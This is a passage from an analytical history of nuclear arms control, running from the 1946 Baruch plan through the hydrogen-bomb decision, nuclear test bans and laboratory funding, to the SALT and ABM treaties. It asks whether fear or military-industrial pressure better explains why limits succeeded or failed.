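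The consultants objected that most of the work of making fuel for power stations is much the same as that of making explosive for bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to work out what its owners intended. They cited an estimate that a single plant for separating the explosive form of uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The work would be too dreary to attract good scientists, and mediocre ones would miss new methods. Each nation would also have a reason to cheat because it would suspect its rivals of cheating.

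So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations altogether. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would:

- own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and do the mining;
- own and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium;
- carry out all research on atomic explosives;
- lease out "denatured" fuel, treated so that it would not readily explode, for reactors that nations or companies could run themselves.

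Inspection would then become much easier. Any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only need to find it. As the consultants put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The Authority's geologists and engineers would do much of the searching during their ordinary work, and would know the technology at least as well as anyone trying to evade them.

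The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country in which they stood. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. This addresses a weakness in the earlier two-state example, which assumed that the victim of cheating always learns of it in time to catch up. Denaturing was a less reliable safeguard. The consultants admitted that a skilled nation could reverse it, and thought that fuel diverted from one large power reactor might yield a few bombs after two or three years.

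The plan threatened the interests of the people who made bombs, yet some of them supported it. Vice-presidents of Monsanto and General Electric were among the five consultants, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, signed the letter that recommended their report as a basis for discussion. The plan would not have harmed those interests at first, however, because the United States could go on making bombs until some later stage, which the report left the government to choose.

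### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman whom he trusted to defend American interests, to present the plan, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), delivered to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment for violations. The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto action by the Security Council, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect a state that broke the atomic treaty. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debate. He also said outright that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls and penalties were working.

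Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June, the treaty would have outlawed atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing stocks within three months. It would also have given them six months to pass laws punishing violations. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time.

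| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority, as owner | The Authority, as owner or manager | National governments |
| How others check | Through the Authority's own work, with some inspection | Much the same | At first hardly at all; later, by international inspectors |
| What happens to violators | Other nations respond as they see fit | Certain punishment, without a veto | National penalties, and Security Council action subject to the veto |
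| When American bombs go | At a later stage, still to be decided | Once controls and penalties work | Within three months |

The Soviet position on inspection softened during the year. In July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. A scientist in the Soviet delegation complained to Moscow in October that this stance made the country look opposed to any verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could work by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

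On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals. Peter Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported that ten members voted for it and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and called the result a triumph for the American plan. But the report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

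Baruch may have chosen the wrong issue to insist on, because no United Nations vote could have forced the Soviet Union to accept punishment, and the original plan already left other nations free to respond once they saw an illegal plant. Some American scientists wanted a more flexible approach. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), members at the Brookhaven laboratory criticised the American delegation for presenting its proposals on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

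Better tactics would probably not have produced a treaty. In August 1945, before any of these talks, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and said Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The United States government regarded the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet troops who remained in Europe, since it had demobilised much of its own army.

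Fear explains the failure better than military-industrial pressure does. Good inspection nearly solved the problem of distrust in the two-state example, but those two states started as equals. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have spent years without a bomb while the United States still had some. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check on Soviet plants. No inspection system could remove that inequality during the transition, and both governments continued their bomb programs.

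### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

While the UN commission argued, Congress decided who would control the bomb at home. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the programme from the army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sponsored the act. It also created a General Advisory Committee of scientists, who elected Oppenheimer chairman.

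The civilian commission made the bombs and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, still had custody of them in October 1949, subject to the president's decision. Members of Congress and Air Force leaders were discussing how to hand them over in an emergency, and McMahon was satisfied that the Air Force could get a bomb instantly.

The Act did little to restrain nuclear weapons. It required civilian control but set no limit on the number or power of the weapons, and the commission's job was to supply them. It did give scientists a formal way to object before the government built something new, and they used it in the autumn of 1949.

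### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. Los Alamos proposed a six-day working week and more staff. Others wanted a new kind of weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. The Super would use the heat from an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen atoms, and adding more of this cheap fuel would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted.

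On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, urged an effort as large as the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon lobbied for it too, as did McMahon. The commission asked its nine advisers for their views, and eight of them met on 29 and 30 October.

None of the eight members would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but doubted that the Super would do more damage for the money than ordinary atomic bombs. In the same report, the members still asked for more atomic explosive and for smaller weapons to use on the battlefield.

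Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a bomb with no upper limit on its power "might become a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, the United States could answer an attack just as well with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that an American refusal would set an example that placed some limit on total war.

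Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but made their advice conditional. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge would need no inspectors because nobody could make much progress without a test, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test that way.

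### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against the Super, with Lilienthal, by then their chairman, in the majority. Truman then sought advice from Lilienthal, Secretary of State Acheson and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson. In The New York Review of Books in 1982, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reconstructed what followed. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon, though they did not ask for a crash programme. Acheson could not see why American restraint should lead to Soviet restraint, and Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave Acheson a solid reason.

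By 19 January 1950, Truman thought the Joint Chiefs' case for the hydrogen bomb made good sense. On 31 January, his three advisers recommended going ahead in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and they nodded. According to one of Acheson's assistants, he said, "In that case, we have no choice." In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

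Truman's written instructions let the Defense Department help set the scale and pace of thermonuclear work. This gave the armed services a say in a programme that the Atomic Energy Act had put under civilian control. Foster, as acting defence secretary, later cited the provision in a memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, when he asked for a review of the effort.

Truman did face pressure to develop the hydrogen bomb. He complained of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", although History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* adds that he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. Most of the pressure came from a few scientists and politicians, and the Joint Chiefs joined in after them. Teller had promoted the idea for years before the Soviet test, so the test cannot have been his original reason. That fits Zuckerman's view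 that the idea for a weapon comes first and the military requirement follows.

But scientists had worked on the theory of the Super for seven years, and the government had never given it high priority. Within about four months of the Soviet test, Truman ordered a programme. The threat had changed, so fear better explains why there was a programme at all. The lobby had more influence on which response Truman chose. Oppenheimer's committee and Lilienthal had both recommended responding to the Soviet test with more atomic bombs. The weapons builders got those bombs as well as the Super.

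Secrecy increased the lobby's influence. The public had no chance to object, and even George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the policy questions, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, so he could not judge the committee's claim that these were enough. The committee's members kept quiet outside official channels, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side.

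### Whether the United States could have waited

Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (*Scientific American*, 1975) considers what would have happened if the United States had taken Oppenheimer's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored the example. The Soviet test of August 1953 burned some fusion fuel, but York did not count it as a true hydrogen bomb. It was probably less powerful than the 500-kiloton American fission bomb tested in November 1952, which York assumed the United States would still have built. He then supposed that the Americans began a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb only after the 1953 Soviet test.

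| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have been roughly even, and the United States would still have had far more atomic bombs. York thought the Soviet Union would more likely have been delayed, because the American test of 1952 had shown that a much more powerful design existed, and its fallout may have held clues to how it worked. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) likewise puts the first Soviet test of a comparable design three years after the American one.

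York had the benefit of hindsight, since nobody in January 1950 knew that the Soviet Union would need until 1955. Bundy found the technical argument persuasive but the political one weak, because a president who held back and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered badly for it.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whose ideas lay behind the Soviet hydrogen bombs, thought Soviet leaders would have pressed on even if the United States had shown restraint. They would have taken restraint for "a clever feint" or for stupidity, according to his words quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*. Sakharov was a young scientist with no part in Stalin's decisions, but the dates support his view. By June 1948, the Soviet government had his teacher, Igor Tamm, helping to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies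 to Bomb Design*.

If Sakharov was right, the six members of the majority were wrong to hope that an American example would restrain Stalin. York's argument still holds, because he already assumed that Stalin would go ahead. So does most of the case for Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which depended on detecting a test rather than on Soviet goodwill. Bundy thought the proposal could have become a ban on hydrogen-bomb tests. Both sides could have continued research, but neither could have been sure its weapon worked without a test that the other would probably notice. Negotiators would still have had to agree on how much fusion to allow in a test, because Oppenheimer's committee favoured testing atomic bombs boosted with a little fusion fuel.

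Nobody proposed a test ban to Truman or lobbied for one, partly because the negotiations of 1946 had failed. In the autumn of 1949, Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any plan less binding than the one the United States had already proposed would cause so much dissent within the government that it would not be ready before the president decided.

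## Nuclear test bans and the weapons laboratories

Designers use nuclear tests to find out whether a new warhead works. A state that stops testing can keep the designs it has already proved, but it will hesitate to rely on a new one. A test ban therefore threatens warhead designers more directly than the officers who would use the weapons.

In 1946 a congressman proposed cancelling an atomic test, but limits on testing reached the international agenda only in 1954. That year fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, proposed a "standstill agreement" on tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated through the later 1950s without success, but in late 1958 they stopped testing while they talked.

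This moratorium had no treaty text, no inspectors and no compensation for the laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 77 American and 34 Soviet tests in 1958, and none by either country in 1959 or 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out 59 tests that year. In 1962 the two countries carried out 175 tests, their highest combined total for any year.

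### The 1963 treaty and the Joint Chiefs' conditions

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public alarm over fallout led President Kennedy to seek a test ban again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, negotiators in Moscow first sought a ban on all tests in July 1963 but, as in earlier talks, could not agree on how to monitor underground explosions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already objected to a complete ban. The State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* records their view that it would endanger national security unless it included on-site inspections and allowed tests too small to detect.

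The negotiators settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions. It did not ban underground testing.

The Chiefs supported the treaty, with reservations. In Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they accepted that the Soviet Union was ahead in the most powerful bombs and that the United States could not catch up without tests in the atmosphere. But they had never thought such bombs very important, and they hoped the treaty would help to divide the Soviet Union from China. Their greatest worry was "euphoria", in which the West would relax and stop paying for its defence. They asked for four safeguards:

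- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories, with programmes that would attract and keep good scientists;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly;
- better means of detecting Soviet violations.

Kennedy promised all this in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 10 September. His letter won over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19.

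Within weeks of the test ban treaty, the Atomic Energy Commission raised its operating budget for weapons from $688 million to $783 million, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the transcript of a closed hearing. Spending on tests more than doubled, from $94 million to $204 million, and most of that increase paid for readiness to carry out tests that the treaty prohibited.

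The commission also wanted $17.9 million for 12 construction projects, including a $255,000 cafeteria extension at Livermore and an occupational health laboratory that Los Alamos had wanted for years but the budget office had struck out. Representative Craig Hosmer asked why weapons work now justified the health laboratory. General A. W. Betts, who directed the commission's military work, could not name a new programme that needed it. He said the country had chosen to improve the laboratories to show their staff that weapons work still mattered. Hosmer questioned whether a health laboratory would excite top scientists.

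The commission was evidently trying to supply the sense of purpose that Herbert York thought weapons builders needed, as well as the income.

| | Tests to the end of 1963 | Average per year | Tests from 1964 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (1945-1992) | 347 | 18 | 683 | 24 |
| Soviet Union (1949-1990) | 221 | 15 | 494 | 18 |

The treaty ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the open air, which was a large gain for public health, though France and China continued theirs for years. But it did not slow testing. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, had promised the Senate that underground tests would pursue as many of the aims of an unrestricted programme as feasible. The National Security Archive describes such tests as having become "a routine event". In 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, credited them with much of the effectiveness of the Poseidon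 and Minuteman III missiles.

Distrust explains why the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, since neither side could be sure of detecting the other's. Military-industrial pressure better explains the scale of the underground testing that followed. The Joint Chiefs wanted the permitted programme to be "aggressive", and the safeguards committed later governments to paying for it.

A second treaty, in 1974, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. When the Carter administration considered a complete ban in 1977, the Joint Chiefs of Staff again advised against it, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980).

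### The 1992 law

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped nuclear testing in August 1985. The Reagan administration did not follow suit, and pressure from the Soviet military forced Gorbachev to allow tests again in 1987, as the physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). In February 1989, radioactive gas leaked from a test in Kazakhstan, and public anger there forced the main Soviet test site to close. The last Soviet test took place in the Arctic in October 1990. Gorbachev declared another moratorium a year later, and his successor, Boris Yeltsin, extended it.

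Three US senators, Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell, attached an amendment on nuclear testing to an energy and water funding bill. The amendment stopped American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 before the end of September 1996, nearly all of them to check safety improvements. After that, it banned American tests unless another country tested.

President George H. W. Bush's administration argued that it needed at least six tests a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*. A senator read out Livermore's technical case for testing in the debate recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992). The laboratory said most warheads lacked modern safety features, such as an explosive that is almost impossible to set off by accident, and that adding these features would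 require tests.

The nuclear testing amendment passed the Senate by 68 to 26 and the House by 224 to 151. Bush had threatened a veto, but the bill also funded the superconducting super collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, a state he needed in that autumn's election. A senior Republican told reporters that this made a veto politically untenable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*. Bush signed the bill but called the testing clause "highly objectionable" in a statement from the White House (1992).

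So funding for the collider's scientists helped to halt the weapons scientists' nuclear tests, though it wasn't the main cause. Congressman Mike Kopetski, who supported the halt, thought the collapse of the Soviet Union had "forced the deciding votes". Congress cancelled the collider in 1993, but the halt on testing continued.

### How the laboratories came to accept the halt

In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, to approve all 15 permitted tests: six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. O'Leary, who had no background in weapons, called a meeting and invited outsiders, including von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert. Both men doubted that the tests were necessary.

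The safety argument was weak. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, which the Navy had already refused because it would make the warheads heavier and shorten the missiles' range. As far as von Hippel could tell, the laboratories also had no specific doubts about the reliability of any weapon.

Once O'Leary was clearly unconvinced, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, made an offer. Von Hippel remembers him saying, in effect, that the laboratories "could see it your way" if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs opposed O'Leary's conclusion that no tests were needed, but Clinton sided with her and extended the moratorium in July 1993.

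The Stockpile Stewardship Program grew out of this bargain to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without exploding any. Scientists simulate a warhead's implosion on supercomputers, then check the simulations against laboratory experiments. In some experiments they squeeze plutonium with chemical explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year reviewers use the results to decide whether every type of warhead would still work and whether any needs a test. So far they have not called for one.

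When von Hippel joined the White House staff that autumn, he found an official holding the budget office to a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme. The laboratory directors each named the investments they would require to support a test ban. The most expensive was Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which cost $3.5 billion and fires 192 lasers at a pellet of hydrogen fuel. In December 2022, it got more energy out of a pellet than the lasers put in for the first time. Some officials had considered Livermore redundant after the Cold War, and von Hippel calls the project the laboratory's "lifeline".

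By 2019 the Energy Department was spending well above Cold War levels on weapons, though the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80%. Von Hippel attributes only part of the growth in spending to stewardship. He also points to bad management, and perhaps to the profit-seeking consortia that had come to run the laboratories.

The science used to maintain warheads without testing has worked better than the weapons laboratories predicted. In 1993 the laboratories argued that American warheads were too finely tuned to last without tests, and they wanted to design sturdier replacements. By 2008 most of the weapons establishment had concluded that it could maintain the existing designs indefinitely, partly by adding more boost gas to widen their performance margins.

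### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Senate

The bargain survived an early challenge. Clinton had warned that if another nation tested, he would order the Energy Department to prepare for tests. China tested in October 1993 and several more times, and France carried out a last series in 1995 and 1996, but the United States did not resume testing.

Meanwhile, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was negotiating a complete ban. Its consensus rule lets any member block a decision, and the talks ended in August 1996 without agreement. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. It enters into force only when all 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can prevent it from taking effect.

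Clinton offered six safeguards modelled on those of 1963, including strong laboratories and the ability to resume testing. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the Joint Chiefs supported ratification of the test ban with these safeguards. In October 1999 the Senate nevertheless voted 48 for and 51 against, short of the 67 votes needed.

The compensation had gone to the laboratories and the military, but the decisive opposition came from Republican senators. Jon Kyl had quietly collected commitments to vote no, and Trent Lott, the majority leader, kept the debate too short for supporters to rally the public. Many opponents doubted that warheads would stay reliable without tests. They also feared that the United States would obey the treaty while other countries cheated, and more funding for Livermore could not resolve that fear.

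### How seismologists detect a test

Whether other countries could cheat on a test ban depends mostly on seismometers. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. An explosion therefore produces stronger compression waves, relative to its slower surface waves, than an earthquake does, and seismologists compare the two kinds of wave. They also estimate the depth, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill. The treaty's monitoring network adds stations that pick up sound waves in the sea and the air, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

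For a test in hard rock, a common rule of thumb relates the seismic magnitude *m* to the explosive power *Y* in kilotons:

*m* ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

A one-kiloton test produces a seismic signal of about magnitude 4.5, which the network should detect anywhere. But a state can muffle, or "decouple", a test by exploding the device inside a large underground chamber, so that less of the shock reaches the rock. In 1966 the United States did this in a Mississippi salt dome and weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. A one-kiloton test muffled that much would produce the signal of a 14-ton explosion, about magnitude 3.1, and might be mistaken for a small earthquake or a mine blast. Larger explosions need larger chambers, so the method suits only small tests.

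Instruments near a test site can detect much smaller explosions than distant ones can. One researcher argued that radioactive traces in the air from April and May 2010 pointed to two small North Korean tests. Seismologists at Columbia University checked the seismic records and ruled out any explosion above one ton, unless someone had muffled it.

Detection is therefore good but imperfect, which was enough in the two-state example. According to von Hippel, the National Academy of Sciences similarly judged after the Senate vote that the treaty would constrain rivals' weapons far more than very small secret tests could help them.

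### Tests since 1996 and the dispute of 2025-26

Only three countries have openly tested since the treaty opened for signature:

| Country | Tests | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| India | 2 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 |
| North Korea | 6 | October 2006 to September 2017 |

None of them had signed the treaty. By comparison, governments carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996.

The treaty is still not in force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The 1992 American law no longer prevents testing either, because its ban lapsed when India tested. The halt has therefore depended, for most of its history, on national policy and on each state's expectation that the others would test if it did.

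President Trump put that expectation in doubt in October 2025, when he ordered "the Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was puzzling because the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads. Some people expected nuclear explosions while others thought he meant missile flights, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, and both countries deny it (Associated Press, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

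In February 2026 the US government accused China of carrying out a muffled nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the seismic data inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site at short notice if the test-ban treaty were in force, but neither the US nor China has ratified it. The treaty's organisation has continued to prepare for such visits. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

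The United States has so far responded without a nuclear explosion. In September it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled nuclear tests, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories. In October it was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). The need for such an arrangement had grown since New START expired in February without a replacement.

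### Whether compensation bought restraint

If von Hippel remembers Narath's offer correctly, its terms matched those in the payoff example, in which the builders would receive compensation equal to what they stood to lose.

Clinton may not have needed to compensate the laboratories in 1993. Von Hippel thought their directors would have struggled to overrule O'Leary, since Clinton and large majorities in Congress favoured a ban. The compensation probably mattered more once those majorities had gone. Republicans took Congress in the 1994 elections and rejected the treaty five years later. If the laboratories had then reported that some warhead needed a test, the treaty's opponents would have had a powerful argument. Instead, using methods funded by the compensation, the laboratories reported that no warhead needed one.

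How the money is spent also matters. In 1963 it paid for more explosions, so the designers lost little by accepting the limit, and the arms race continued through underground tests. After 1993 the money went to computers and lasers, and the laboratories' income no longer depended on testing.

The compensation that the weapons laboratories received for the test ban preserved their lobby. It saved Livermore and supported a weapons budget above Cold War levels for a far smaller arsenal, which is more than the threat justified. The safeguards attached to the ban also preserved the ability to resume testing. This was a poor bargain for a government that wanted fewer nuclear weapons rather than fewer tests.

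A sceptic could add that the United States gave up little by halting its tests. It has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so a halt preserves an American lead in knowledge. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would too, which would give them a chance to catch up. That advantage helps to explain why the halt has lasted, though it was just as real in 1992, when the administration and the laboratories wanted to keep testing.

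The recent pressure to resume nuclear testing has come mainly from people other than those the government compensated for the halt. Trump justified his order to resume by pointing to what rival countries were doing. In Nevada, where testing would bring work, business leaders and elected officials have joined a coalition against it, according to a notice published with Moniz's *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*. But Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, called in November 2026 for new tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear explosion, according to *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing* (Bolt, 2026). Funding for the warhead laboratories does not go to Anduril, a drone maker, so it gives Luckey no reason to accept the halt.

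## Limits on missiles and warheads, from SALT to the end of New START

Test bans limit what weapons designers can learn, but from 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also limited the weapons themselves. They began with strategic forces, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each could strike the other's homeland. According to *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), New START, which expired in February 2026, was the eighth of these agreements. Some of the eight stopped weapons that powerful people wanted to build, while others capped one part of the arsenal but still allowed weapons builders to expand another.

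### SALT I and multiple warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. The United States could keep its 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement also capped each side's submarine missiles.

By then designers could put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, sit on a small manoeuvring stage called a bus. After the main engines burn out, the bus releases one warhead towards the first target, adjusts its course, releases the next, and so on. The United States put its first MIRVed missiles into service in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later.

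The United States converted 550 land-based missiles to the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, and 496 submarine missiles to the Poseidon, which carried about ten. The older missiles in those 1,046 launchers could hit about 1,046 targets. The new ones could hit about

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 = 6,610.

Pentagon estimates from the 1970s, which include the weapons on bombers, show the effect on the two arsenals:

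| | American strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, as the first MIRVs entered service | about 4,000 | about 1,800 |
| 1972, when SALT I froze launchers | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| Start of 1979 | about 9,200 | about 5,000 |

Both sides broadly kept to the freeze, and the Soviet warhead total still doubled.

The difficulty of verification partly explains the gap in the agreement. Satellite images show how many silos a country has but not how many warheads each missile carries. In 1970 the Americans offered to ban MIRVs if inspectors could visit Soviet sites, and Moscow refused. It offered to ban production but allow tests, which would have let it catch up. A ban on flight tests alone would have been easier to check, like the ban on hydrogen-bomb tests that Fermi and Rabi's proposal might have become. But the United States began testing MIRVs in 1968 and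 the Soviet Union in 1973, so a test ban would have either preserved an American lead or made the United States give up a weapon it had nearly finished.

Military-industrial pressure may explain why the MIRV programme survived the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972. American planners had first justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, yet the United States kept installing them after the treaty limited those defences to 200 interceptors. But there were other motives, since extra warheads let the services cover more targets with a fixed number of missiles. This fits Kurth's doubt that the contractors' need for work explained MIRVs.

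The armed services also received compensation for the limits. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Congress that he could support the SALT agreements only if it funded new strategic weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. As with the test ban of 1963, limiting one activity helped to secure funding for others.

MIRVs made both countries less safe in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, explain that one missile with MIRVs can threaten up to ten silos. If those silos also hold MIRVed missiles, the defender could lose many warheads to a single missile, so its leaders may feel they must fire first.

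After SALT began, the United States and the Soviet Union took two decades to agree on a cap on warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, but the Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. START I, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to cap deployed strategic warheads, at 6,000 for each side under its counting rules. Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that treaties required cuts in warheads only as relations between the two countries improved. Governments decided that they needed fewer weapons, then wrote the lower numbers into treaties.

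### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Missile defence had the military and industrial backers that the pessimistic argument would predict. The US Army had worked on interceptors since the 1950s, with Western Electric as its main contractor and Bell Laboratories as designer. In 1967 President Johnson approved a system to protect cities. Residents of suburbs around Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to living beside nuclear-armed interceptors, so President Nixon moved the system to the missile fields of the northern plains and renamed it Safeguard. In August 1969 an amendment to stop it failed in the Senate on a 50 to 50 tie, and the Army kept its programme.

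The 1972 treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Two years later the parties reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union used its site to defend Moscow. The United States completed its site in North Dakota on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down.

The Army and its contractors therefore lost, although they had won the vote in 1969. One reason is that the weapon had little value, because an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors, and MIRVs increased that cost advantage. The treaty was also easy to check, because a missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build and that satellites can see. Congress might have killed Safeguard even without a treaty, but the treaty held the Soviet Union to one site, which made it much easier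 for Congress to close the American one.

The treaty survived a stronger challenge in the 1980s. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences partly based in space, cost roughly $30 billion over ten years and employed many of the largest arms makers. His administration tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow more testing, but senators who had studied the negotiating record resisted. The United States never deployed any of the planned defences. The contractors were paid for research, which the treaty mostly allowed, much as the weapons laboratories later accepted funding in return for not testing.

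President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. He cited the missile threat from states such as North Korea and Iran, which had not been a concern when the treaty was signed. Arms makers welcomed the decision, but they had wanted missile defence for decades, so their wishes alone do not explain the timing. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles. The treaty had allowed 100, but it had banned the kind of national defence that these interceptors formed.

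The withdrawal affected what Russia built. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to American missile defences, including the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo. New START covered neither weapon, and Russia said it tested both in October 2025.

### The treaty that eliminated a class of missile

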